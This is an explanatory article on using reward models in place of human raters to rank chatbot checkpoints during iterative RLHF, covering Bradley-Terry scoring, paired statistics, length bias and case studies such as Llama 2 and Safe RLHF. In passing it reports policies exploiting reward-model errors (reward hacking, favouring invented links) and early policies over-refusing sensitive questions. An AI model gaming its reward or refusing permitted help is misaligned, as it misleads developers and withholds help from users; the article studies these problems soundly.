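# Using a reward model in place of human raters to compare chatbot checkpoints during iterative RLHF

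## What is being compared in iterative RLHF, and why not ask people every time?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that turns the system's behaviour into a number, and the system learns by trial and error to raise that number. For many tasks, nobody can write a good formula. People recognise a helpful reply when they read it, for example, but they cannot define one in code. RLHF replaces the formula with a reward model, a second model that developers fit to records of what people preferred. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to work that two groups published independently in 2011, and lists among the advantages of a separate reward model that it can be evaluated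 on its own.

Iterative RLHF produces many versions of a chatbot, because each training run leaves a series of saved copies, or checkpoints, and developers start many runs with different settings. To choose between two checkpoints, developers can show people a response from each and ask which is better. They can also score both responses with the reward model, which they trained to predict that choice. Using the reward model costs very little per comparison, and developers commonly use it for most choices and keep human ratings for a few important ones.

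### One round of training

At the start of a round, a person reads a prompt and two responses, usually from the current version of the chatbot (the "policy"), and picks the better one. The developers collect thousands of these choices and train a reward model to predict them. Then they hold the reward model fixed and train the policy to write responses that score highly. The new policy generates responses for the next round of comparisons.

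*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes such a cycle at Anthropic. The team updated its reward models (which it calls preference models) and its policies roughly once a week for about five weeks, and gathered 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. The team believed that its reward models became unreliable at high scores because they had been trained on few high-scoring responses. A trained policy writes responses that score higher than most of the older examples, so the team repeated the cycle to collect more of this data.

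Real projects are less regular than this. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts and changed their procedure as labels accumulated instead of repeating three fixed steps. Most of the comparison data for OpenAI's InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) came from models trained only to imitate human-written answers, and a smaller part came from policies trained against a reward model.

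Raters choose between two responses side by side because separate scores can be hard to compare. In the work for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers first rated responses from 1 to 10, but two good labelers often used the scale differently. The ratings also drifted during training, because labelers adjusted to what the changing policy produced. With this drift, a 7 from the first week and a 7 from the fifth mean different things, which is a serious problem for comparing checkpoints across weeks.

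### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. For a given prompt, response A receives a score r_A and response B a score r_B. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links the scores to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Lambert (2026) derives the formula in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by assuming that each item has a hidden positive strength p and that a judge picks A over B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives the expression above.

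Only the difference between two reward model scores matters. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary and a score of 2 has no meaning by itself. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

Training adjusts the model so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

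loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) = ln(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

Suppose the model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together. With enough such pairs, B's score ends up higher than A's. A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69 on every pair.

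The formula assumes that a single number per response captures everything that decides the choice, and this assumption matters for ranking. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the score gaps add up and the model must predict that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Human preferences don't have to follow this pattern. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

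Raters can supply pairs faster by ranking several responses at once. In the InstructGPT project, a labeler ranked 4 to 9 responses to one prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are strongly correlated. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so the team trained it on all the pairs from a prompt together.

Papers often report comparisons between whole chatbots as Elo scores, a scale borrowed from chess. The formula has the same shape, with the base and the unit changed:

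win rate of A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_B − Elo_A)/400))

A one-point difference in reward-model score is equivalent to a difference of 400 / ln 10, or about 174, Elo points, and corresponds to a win rate of 73%. Bai and colleagues deliberately keep the two scales separate, using Elo for crowdworkers' choices and the raw score for the reward model's predictions.

### From scores to a new policy

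Developers use the scores to change the policy in two main ways. The first is reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely, while limiting how much each update can change the policy.

The second is rejection sampling with fine-tuning. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and the developer ranks them by reward-model score, then fine-tunes the policy on the top ones as if people had written them as examples. The steps are simple, but Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the practical details, such as which prompts to use and how to select the reward model, are poorly documented. Some teams skip the fine-tuning and serve the highest-scoring of several samples.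 Bai and colleagues collected part of their data this way, usually with the best of 16.

With PPO, developers normally subtract a "KL penalty" from the score. The penalty is a coefficient β times the logarithm of how many times more probable the response is under the new policy than under the starting model. Averaged over the policy's responses, this logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main runs, so a response that became a thousand times more probable lost about 0.35 points. They say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps responses close to those in the reward model's training data, where its scores deserve some trust. The second purpose matters for measurement because a policy optimized hard enough against a reward model can score higher without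 giving better responses.

### The choices that need a comparison

Developers first compare training settings, or hyperparameters. Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies of 1.3 billion parameters from the same starting model against the same reward model, with KL coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05. The policies ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 from the starting model, but a developer can't tell from those distances which policy writes the best summaries.

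The data mixture raises the same problem. Bai and colleagues trained policies on different proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data, two aims that trade off against each other, and had to find which proportion gave the best assistant. A developer must also decide when to stop a run. The 6.7-billion-parameter run of Stiennon and colleagues lasted a million episodes in batches of 256, so they could have saved a checkpoint at about 3,900 points. At the end of the round, someone picks one or a few candidates whose responses raters will compare next. Much less often, the company chooses which version to release.

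Mistakes in these decisions have different consequences. A poor learning rate wastes some computing time, and the next experiment may reveal it. A poor choice of candidate for the next round affects the comparisons that raters make, and through them the next reward model. A poor release reaches the public. It is therefore reasonable to rely more on human judgement for the decisions with more serious consequences, even without considering how long rating takes.

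### How many judgements people would have to make

A round with 20 candidates, a modest number, has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 distinct pairs. If three people compare each pair on each of 500 prompts, the round requires 190 × 500 × 3 = 285,000 judgements.

None of these numbers is excessive. With 500 independent prompts and two checkpoints of nearly equal quality, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.2 percentage points, so a true result of 52 to 48 could not be reliably distinguished from a tie. Using three raters per item also helps. On a part of their data with enough overlapping labels, Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice of three labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. They still collected only one label for most comparisons because they wanted to cover more comparisons.

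Their released dataset has 64,832 comparisons of short summaries, and they report that their training set took thousands of labeler hours. The imagined round needs more than four times as many judgements, on chatbot replies that are often much longer. At the pace of Anthropic's online data collection, about 4,400 comparisons a week, one round would take 65 weeks, though the process is meant to repeat weekly. A richer developer could hire more people and collect comparisons faster.

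A sensible developer would not run every pair either. Comparing 19 candidates with the twentieth as a common reference takes 19 × 500 × 3 = 28,500 judgements, a tenth of the full count, but makes comparisons among the 19 less certain. At the Anthropic pace, this would still take more than six weeks. The reward model needs only one score per response, or 10,000 scores for all 20 candidates, and can produce them while the runs are still going. Bai and colleagues say that collecting extra human feedback for such tests is potentially "slow and expensive". In a Manning textbook chapter on preference data, the two main difficulties are still cost and the need to collect comparisons on responses from the model being trained.

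Older automatic measures are also cheap, but they do this job badly. ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference, agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs when both summaries came from supervised models. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement fell to about 50%, the level of chance, on pairs from a policy trained with human feedback. Their reward models agreed with labelers on 62% of such pairs, which is better than chance but not enough to justify no longer asking people.

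### Whose judgement the score predicts

Human raters may be crowdworkers, trained annotators or experts, and their preparation differs greatly. Crowdworkers are hired through online platforms for general judgement. Bai and colleagues recruited theirs on Mechanical Turk and Upwork, selected them mainly by spot-checking their writing, and let them apply their own idea of "helpful". Trained annotators follow instructions and have their work corrected. For the summarisation project, researchers paid labelers to train on shared examples and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Experts know the subject, as a doctor reading medical answers does, or know the intended behaviour closely, as members of the research team do.

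The groups do not fully agree with one another, or among themselves. In the InstructGPT project, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. On one set of summaries, Stiennon and colleagues measured 77% agreement between labelers and researchers, and 73% between researchers. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. Open-ended conversation is a less constrained task than summarising a post, so the lower figure alone does not show that the crowdworkers were careless. Agreement also depends on how hard the comparisons are within a task. In the summarisation study, it fell to around 65% on the hardest ones, which were between two varied samples from a single trained policy. Comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints of one run are likely to be about as hard.

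A reward model learns to predict the preferences of the group that labelled its data, including that group's habits. Anthropic's crowdworkers were not expected to check facts, and they often preferred responses with web links that did not work. A reward model that fits their choices well will tend to score such responses highly, so a checkpoint that invents links may rank above one that does not. Although this ranking would accurately predict what those crowdworkers would choose, it would be a poor guide to a careful expert's choices.

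Bai and colleagues describe win rates, Elo scores and reward-model scores as conceptually interchangeable. But when crowdworkers compared checkpoints from the team's weekly rounds, the resulting Elo scores did not match the reward model's predictions. When can the reward model's score replace the judgement of the people whose choices it was built to predict, or of the experts the developer would rather have asked?

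## How does a reward model turn responses into a ranking of checkpoints?

A reward model scores one response to one prompt at a time. To rank checkpoints, developers sample responses from each one, average the scores, and order the checkpoints by their averages. The ranking is subject to sampling error because each average covers only some of the responses a checkpoint could write.

### The procedure

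For two checkpoints, A and B, the steps are:

1. Fix a set of prompts that resembles what users will ask and is absent from the training data of the reward model and the policies.
2. Generate a response to every prompt from each checkpoint under the same settings, including the system instructions, sampling temperature and length limit.
3. Score every response with one reward model, whose parameters stay frozen throughout.
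4. For each prompt, subtract B's score from A's.
5. Aggregate these differences, usually as their mean or as the share of prompts on which A scores higher (the win rate).
6. Attach an interval. The standard error of the mean is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of prompts. A 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

With a longer list of candidates, a developer can use the starting model as B every time and sort the candidates by their results against it.

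Step 3 adds very little noise. In *Poolwise*, a study of reward models as filters for training data, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) rescored responses with three reward models on different hardware and at higher numerical precision. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or more. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from which prompts happen to be in the set and which responses the checkpoints produce.

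The subtraction in step 4 cancels any constant the reward model adds to the scores of all responses to the same prompt. The model can add a different constant for each prompt without changing its training loss, because the loss compares only responses to the same prompt. It might score every answer to a recipe request near 4 and every answer to a tax question near −1. If A had answered more recipe requests than B, its plain average would be higher for that reason alone.

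These constants can carry information. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted an estimate of them and kept the top-scoring 30% of a pool of responses, the human-rated helpfulness of the kept responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale for all six of their main reward models. This matters when filtering a dataset across many prompts, but not when comparing checkpoints on identical prompts.

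Pairing also narrows the interval. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so the estimate itself stays the same. Its variance, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out, is

Var(mean difference) = (Var(r_A) + Var(r_B) − 2 Cov(r_A, r_B)) / n

The covariance is large when both checkpoints' responses score high on the same prompts, as one would expect of two checkpoints from the same run.

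### A worked example

Suppose checkpoint A's responses score 0.30 higher than checkpoint B's on average over 500 prompts, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.8. The standard error is 1.8/√500, or about 0.08, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.46. The whole interval is above zero, so A's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

An unpaired analysis could miss this lead. If each checkpoint's scores have a standard deviation of 3 across prompts and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.82, their differences have the standard deviation assumed here. Ignoring the correlation would give a standard error of 0.19 and an interval from −0.07 to 0.67, which includes zero.

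At 174 Elo points to one point of score, the lead of 0.30 is about 52 Elo points, with an interval from 25 to 80. Applying the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry formula to 0.30 gives a preference of about 57% for A. Both conversions assume that the reward model is calibrated. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, but those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning that people preferred the higher-scoring response somewhat more often than the scores predicted.

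The 57% is the predicted preference on an imaginary prompt where A leads by exactly 0.30. On the real prompts, A might lead by 3 on one and trail by 2 on the next. Because the sigmoid flattens at both ends, a lead of 3 implies a 95% preference and a lead of 6 implies 99.8%. Doubling the lead therefore adds less than five percentage points, but it doubles the prompt's contribution to the mean. To predict how often people would choose A, the developer should convert each prompt's difference into a probability and then average the probabilities. If the 500 differences follow a bell curve, the answer is about 55%. Lambert makes the same point about reward models that predict correctness at every word fragment, where a sigmoid of the average score is not the average of the probabilities.

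The interval covers only sampling error. With 5,000 prompts, it would shrink to 0.30 ± 0.05, even if every expert preferred B.

The same arithmetic can be run before the experiment. Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a true difference δ, which for one response per prompt comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

at the usual 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection. With s at 1.8, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 2,500 prompts. A set of 500 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more, or 39 Elo points. Neighbouring checkpoints may well be closer than that.

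### Mean difference or win rate?

Win rate and mean reward difference can rank two checkpoints differently. Suppose checkpoint A beats checkpoint B by 0.2 on six prompts and loses by 1.0 on the other four. A's win rate is 60%, but its mean difference is (6 × 0.2 − 4 × 1.0)/10 = −0.28. The predicted probability that people prefer A averages 44% across the ten prompts, so if the reward model is calibrated, people would choose B more often overall.

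The mean is better than the win rate when the sizes of the score gaps are reliable and large failures matter. If the score differences are normally distributed, the win rate also needs about 1.6 times as many prompts as the mean to detect the same small lead, because a lead of 0.01 and a lead of 3 both count as one win. But a few extreme scores can move the mean, and the reward model had the least training data for such scores.

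The win rate is the better choice when the developer trusts the order of the reward model's scores but not the size of the gaps between them. It stays the same under any distortion of the scale that preserves that order. It also has the same form as a human side-by-side test, so the two are easy to compare. However, it counts even trivial differences in score as full wins. Averaged probabilities are a reasonable compromise because they reflect the size of each gap, but no single prompt can contribute more than one full win.

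In practice the choice may matter less than the ten-prompt example suggests. Bai and colleagues computed Elo scores for a series of checkpoints on the same crowdworker conversations, once from mean reward-model scores and once from the reward model's choices in each comparison, and the results did not differ significantly. That was one training run with one family of reward models, and computing both numbers takes no extra work. If they have opposite signs, the developer should read the responses on the prompts with the largest losses before choosing.

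With more than two checkpoints, mean scores on a common prompt set always produce a consistent order, but pairwise win rates can form a cycle. Suppose that on three prompts A scores 3, 1 and 2, B scores 2, 3 and 1, and C scores 1, 2 and 3. All three have a mean of 2, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two prompts out of three. To get a single order from pairwise wins, Bai and colleagues fit scores to the win counts by maximum likelihood. This means minimising the reward model's training loss over all the comparisons, with one score per checkpoint instead of one per response. For a single pair in which A wins N_A times and B wins N_B times, the solution is r_A − r_B = ln(N_A/N_B). If A wins on 283 of the 500 prompts in the worked example, the fitted gap is 0.27, or 46 Elo points, compared with 52 from the mean. The same fit gives the three checkpoints in the cycle equal scores,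 which hides the cycle. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that information is lost whenever all paired comparisons are reduced to one Elo number, or to comparisons with one reference model. A developer choosing between two close finalists should therefore compare them directly.

### Scores from different reward models

When each round uses a new reward model, scores from different rounds can't be compared, because each reward model has its own arbitrary zero. If the first round's checkpoint averaged 1.2 under that round's reward model and the second round's averaged 0.7 under the next, the drop would not be evidence that the second checkpoint was worse.

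The safest remedy is to keep the old responses and rescore them with one current reward model. Bai and colleagues instead used what they call mean removal, subtracting from each reward model's scores its average on a held-out dataset of several thousand samples. This gives the reward models a common zero if the same dataset is used for all of them. The team acknowledged that unrelated plots in its paper may have used different datasets, so readers cannot safely compare scores across those plots.

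Subtracting the mean score gives reward models a common zero, but their scores can still differ in spread. When Bai and colleagues scored the same set of policies with reward models of several sizes, the larger models gave scores that were further apart, even after centring. A lead of 0.3 on one reward model may therefore correspond to 0.5 on another, so score growth between rounds can be compared reliably only if the same reward model did all the scoring.

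### Temperature and repeated samples

Sampling temperature controls how much randomness goes into each word choice. Using one temperature for every checkpoint can favour some of them. In *Llama 2*, the report on Meta's open chatbots of that name, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) drew up to 100 responses per prompt at different temperatures and recorded the highest reward-model score. The best temperature changed during training, and after RLHF it was between 1.2 and 1.3 for 10 to 100 responses. A related setting, top-p sampling, excludes unlikely words. Bai and colleagues found that their RLHF policies gave better responses without it, presumably because the policies had been trained without it, so they removed it for every checkpoint in the comparison. The gaps between the starting models were smaller than in the team's earlier work, which the team attributed mainly to its earlier use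 of top-p sampling.

A good default is the sampling temperature that users will get. If each checkpoint would ship with its own tuned temperature, the developer can first tune each one on prompts not used in the comparison. Lowering the temperature just to reduce noise is a mistake, because it changes the behaviour under study and, as Miller shows, can increase the variance. In his example of true-or-false questions, where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero triples the smallest achievable variance of the scores, from 1/12 to 1/4.

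Drawing several responses per prompt and averaging their scores is a better way to reduce noise. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports a standard error of 4% for a paired comparison, and 1 to 2% when responses are also averaged. Averaging can only help so much, because extra responses don't reduce the noise from the choice of prompts. Suppose that 2.0 of the variance of 3.24 in the worked example comes from random sampling of responses and 1.24 from real variation between prompts. Four responses per prompt from each checkpoint reduce the total variance to 1.74 and the standard error from 0.08 to 0.059. An analyst who treated the 2,000 differences as independent would report 0.040, which is too small by a third. Every checkpoint also needs the same number of responses, and their scores should be summarized by the average, not the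 maximum. In the experiments of Touvron and colleagues, the highest score rose with the number of samples while the median stayed flat, so comparing the best of ten responses from one checkpoint with a single response from another would favor the first because it had more attempts.

To check whether the intervals are accurate, the developer can sample the same checkpoint twice, treat the two sets of responses as if they came from different checkpoints, and run the whole procedure. The true difference is zero, so a 95% interval should include zero in about 19 of 20 such tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind, and cites work by Messing that found standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines to be 40 to 60% too small. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, two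 evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

### Length, conversations and safety

Reward models often score longer responses higher even when they are no better. Some developers subtract a fixed penalty, for instance 0.001 points per character. At that rate, A's lead of 0.30 would disappear if its responses were 300 characters (roughly 50 words) longer than B's. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) estimate the penalty from the scores themselves. They fit a smooth curve of score against length over all the responses, then subtract from each score the value the curve predicts for that length. They tested this correction by having eight open reward models rank 184 chatbots on 805 prompts, a task very close to ranking checkpoints. The corrected rankings agreed better with GPT-4's evaluations and with human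 preferences.

The method assumes that true quality does not depend on length. When users need longer answers, such as a full recipe, the correction removes some real quality along with the bias. A sensible check is to compute the ranking with and without the correction and report each checkpoint's average response length. If the order changes, length accounts for much of the apparent difference, and a person should look at the responses. The length limit in step 2 also needs attention, because a low limit cuts off a wordy checkpoint's responses mid-sentence.

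A test prompt is usually a conversation written by other models and people, to which the checkpoint adds only the last reply. In real use, the checkpoint writes every reply, so its early mistakes affect later turns. Bai and colleagues found that this difference explained a significant part of the gap between their reward model's predictions and the crowdworkers' Elo scores. It mattered far more than the choice between mean score and win rate. If a language model plays the user, each checkpoint can write every reply in a test conversation too. But two checkpoints' conversations diverge after the first reply, so their later replies answer different prompts, and only whole conversations can be paired.

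Test prompts taken from the same conversation are not independent. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one computed as if the questions were independent. Treating each conversation as one unit corrects for this.

Helpfulness and safety need separate rankings because a combined average depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a new checkpoint gains 0.8 on safety prompts and loses 0.4 on helpfulness prompts. With equal numbers of each, the average rises by 0.2, but if 80% of the prompts are about helpfulness, it falls by 0.16. Bai and colleagues plotted the two scores separately and found that one of their policies was near the top of the range on harmlessness but could still improve on helpfulness. At that stage of the project, many policies answered any remotely sensitive question by urging the user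 to seek professional help.

Averages also hide rare, serious failures, so counting the responses below a threshold can be more useful for safety. Touvron and colleagues trained a separate safety reward model and, during policy training, treated responses that scored below 0.15 on its scale from 0 to 1 as unsafe. On their test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. Such a count can help rank checkpoints, but a low count doesn't establish that a checkpoint is safe.

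### Picking the best of many candidates

A confidence interval for one comparison is too optimistic if the developer picked that comparison from many. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and their average scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.08. The highest of the 20 averages will, on average, be 0.15 above the truth, which makes the winner seem 26 Elo points better than it is. A second run would probably produce a different winner. If the developer tests each checkpoint against a fixed standard of the same quality, there is about a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval will lie entirely above zero.

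One answer is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, which raises the lead required for significance from 0.16 to 0.24. The lead of 0.30 in the worked example would still pass. Resampling gives more information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski draw prompts at random with replacement many times and repeat their whole selection on each draw. Applied to checkpoints, this would show how often each candidate comes first. If the winner came first in only 30% of the draws, there would be little evidence that it is the best checkpoint.

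Choosing the top-scoring candidate is still reasonable, since the evidence doesn't favour any other, but its score is probably too high. If true quality varies among the candidates about as much as the noise does, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is luck. The developer can get an unbiased figure by taking the best three or four candidates, generating new responses to prompts not used in the first selection, and scoring those. If the same prompts are then reused to pick winners in later rounds, their scores become biased too, because selection gradually favours checkpoints that happen to do well on them.

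## How have developers used model scores to choose between checkpoints?

In the simplest documented case, the developers had not trained any of the candidate checkpoints against the reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT team fine-tuned a model on human-written answers and had to decide how many passes to make through them. Developers usually decide this using validation loss, which is higher when the model assigns less probability to human-written answers it did not train on. By this measure the model began to overfit after one pass, but the team chose the final checkpoint by its reward-model score on the validation set instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that passes beyond the first raised both that score and human preference ratings.

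Validation loss and the reward model's scores favoured different checkpoints, and people's preferences matched the reward model's scores. This is probably because validation loss penalises every departure from one person's wording, even when the model's phrasing is just as good, while the reward model scores what the model writes. But checkpoints trained by imitation have no chance to learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Choosing is harder among checkpoints trained to raise the score, as Meta's Llama 2 chatbots were in 2023.

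### Llama 2 through five rounds

Meta's team named its successive chatbot versions RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. In each round, it trained several variants ("ablations"), compared their scores under the latest reward models, and picked the best. Human raters evaluated only the major versions. The team said it took this approach to save money and iterate faster.

Using a reward model greatly reduced the number of human judgements Meta needed. Its human comparison of Llama 2 with ChatGPT used 4,173 prompts and three raters per prompt, or about 12,500 judgements. Testing ten ablations this way in each of the five rounds would have taken about 626,000 judgements, equivalent to 44% of the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected to train its reward models. The team also used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop a PPO run, and human raters could hardly have supplied those in time. A run on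 the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, took 200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours.

Meta kept retraining its helpfulness and safety reward models. Annotators supplied new comparisons in weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 pairs in the first to 249,356 in the fourteenth. Like Anthropic, Meta collected comparisons of the newest policy's responses before each new round to keep the reward models accurate on those responses.

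Even so, the reward models often disagreed with individual annotators. On held-out pairs, the helpfulness model matched the annotator's choice 63.2% of the time and the safety model 64.5%. The helpfulness model matched 80.7% of the time when annotators had called one response "significantly better", but only 54.7% when they had called it negligibly better or were unsure. These close pairs became much more common in later batches, because the policies had improved and annotators often saw two good responses.

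Meta's own reward models predicted these annotators' preferences better than the alternatives it tested, which made them its best automatic option for choosing between two versions of Llama 2. GPT-4, prompted to choose the better of two answers, agreed with the annotators on 58.6% of helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of safety pairs. Two public reward models agreed with them on 53% and 54% of helpfulness pairs, close to chance.

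### How Meta checked the scores

A reward model learns from pairs of responses, so its score for a single response might mean little. To check, Meta's team collected a test set of helpfulness and safety prompts and had three annotators rate the quality of each answer on a seven-point scale. The team then plotted the average reward-model score against the human rating. It judged the reward models well calibrated overall and took this as support for using a single response's score to measure its quality.

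The plot shows whether answers that people rate higher also get higher scores on average. This is a looser sense of "calibrated" than a match between predicted and actual preference rates. A reward model could be calibrated in this sense and still rank two checkpoints wrongly. For example, if it added 0.3 points to any answer with a bulleted list, scores could still rise with quality across all answers, but a checkpoint that uses lists in every answer would score 0.3 points higher than an equally good one that never does.

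The team also worried about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it, so it scored its policies with a second, more general reward model trained on a variety of open-source preference datasets. If a policy had learned to exploit the in-house model, its in-house score should have kept rising while its score from the general model stalled or fell. The team saw no such divergence and suggested that retraining in every round may have helped prevent it.

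This evidence is weaker than it looks because Meta had mixed open-source preference data into its own reward models' training, so the general model may have shared some of those models' errors. If the general model was also as inaccurate on Llama 2's responses as the two public reward models, it could have missed a real divergence. A stricter test would train a separate reward model on comparisons involving Llama 2's responses and keep those comparisons out of the in-house models' training data.

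The team also compared the new version with the previous one without collecting extra ratings. Annotators were already comparing responses from two model variants to produce training data, so the team included both versions in the next batch. Each choice between the two also counted as a vote on whether the new version was better. If only one in twenty of the 49,375 pairs in the fifth batch had compared the new version with the old one, the win rate would have had a standard error of about one percentage point.

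The annotators wrote new prompts for these comparisons, so the new version could not have been selected for doing well on them. One drawback is that the team varied the sampling temperature between responses, which adds a difference unrelated to the checkpoints. Another is that the votes arrive after the reward model has chosen the new version, so they can reveal a mistake but not prevent it. Still, developers who collect comparisons every round anyway seem to have little reason not to use them to check the reward model's choice.

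### Three judges of one chatbot

Meta measured its progress against ChatGPT with its own reward models, with GPT-4 and with human raters.

| Judge | Prompts | Result for Llama 2 against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward models | 584 helpfulness, 1,586 safety | Win rate above 50% on both after V3 |
| GPT-4 | The same prompts | Win rate above 60% for the latest version |
| Human raters | 4,173 helpfulness prompts | 70B model: 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses |

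The Llama 2 team acknowledged that its reward models might favour its own chatbot, so it used GPT-4 as a more neutral judge and randomly swapped the order of the two responses. As the team expected, Llama 2's lead was smaller under GPT-4. The lead nearly disappeared with human raters, who favoured the 70B model in about 52% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. Its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 6 if the prompts are independent. The lead was equivalent to at least 70 Elo points when GPT-4 judged the responses and about 12 when humans did.

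Different prompts may explain part of the gap between GPT-4 and the human raters. The human evaluation covered only helpfulness, and the team says it included no coding or reasoning prompts. GPT-4 and the reward models judged the same prompts, so the gap between them must have another cause. The policies may have learned to produce responses that these particular reward models score highly. The reward models may also have misjudged ChatGPT's responses because they were trained mostly on Llama 2's.

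The second explanation would be less worrying for checkpoint selection, because a bias against ChatGPT's style affects two Llama 2 ablations equally and cancels when a developer compares them. A bias towards policies that have exploited the reward model can still distort the comparison, since one ablation may have exploited it more than the other.

The human result depended on the test conditions too. Meta had given both chatbots the same system prompt, which instructed them to be helpful, safe and honest. When it removed the prompt from ChatGPT and repeated the evaluation, Llama 2's share of wins rose from 36% to 44%. That 8-point rise was more than twice the original gap between the two chatbots.

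Raters also disagreed with one another. Meta measured their consistency with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit when two ratings on an ordered scale are close. The values ran from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. They were lower when the models were similar, such as the 70B model and ChatGPT, and higher when one model was clearly better. Using five raters instead of three in earlier trials had not significantly changed the results or the agreement. A small human evaluation therefore might not have separated two similar ablations any better than the reward models did.

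These human evaluations compared Meta's model with other companies' chatbots. They show that Meta's process ended with a competitive model, but not whether the reward models picked the best ablation in any round. To test that, raters would have had to compare the chosen ablation with the rejected ones.

### The version that forgot how to rhyme

An average reward model score can hide a regression in one skill, as happened with Llama 2. Up to V3, the team trained each version only on top-scoring responses from the previous version. Llama 2's reward model scores rose steadily, and after V3 they were higher than ChatGPT's on both helpfulness and safety. But the team noticed from reading the model's responses that V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines of poetry.

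Such a loss is hard to detect from the average score. If one prompt in a hundred asks for verse, and the average score on those prompts falls by a full point, the overall average falls by only 0.01. That change is too small to detect with a few hundred prompts, and gains on other prompts would offset it anyway. The reward model may also be poor at judging rhyme. In later rounds the team added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data and reported considerable improvements, but gave no figures.

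Separate average scores for categories such as poetry, coding and translation would help reveal losses in the capabilities a developer thinks to list. Reading a sample of responses can also reveal losses nobody expected. The sample can be small if the failure is common within its category. For example, a reader who looks at twenty poems will notice if half of them don't rhyme.

### One evaluation model for several rounds

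Meta judged each round with its latest reward models, while a group at Peking University trained a separate pair of models for evaluation. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) took Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, through three rounds of training, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round they trained a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harm, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. For evaluation, they trained a "unified" version of each model on equal amounts of comparison data from all three rounds, which put the rounds on a common scale. They did not use the unified models to train any policy.

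The cost model also has a meaningful zero. Crowdworkers labelled each response as safe or harmful, in addition to comparing pairs. For each response, training added the loss

−ln σ(s × cost)

where σ is the sigmoid function and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. This pushes harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it. Developers can then count how many of a checkpoint's responses fall on the harmful side, as well as averaging the scores.

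The unified reward model matched the crowdworkers' choice on 73.95% of test pairs, and the unified cost model on 70.44%. The sign of the cost model's score, which classifies a response as harmful or safe, was correct for 85.83% of responses. By these scores, about half of Alpaca's responses were harmful, but most of Beaver-v3's were safe. Human labels showed a similar difference, with the share of harmful responses falling from 53.08% for Alpaca to 2.45% for Beaver-v3.

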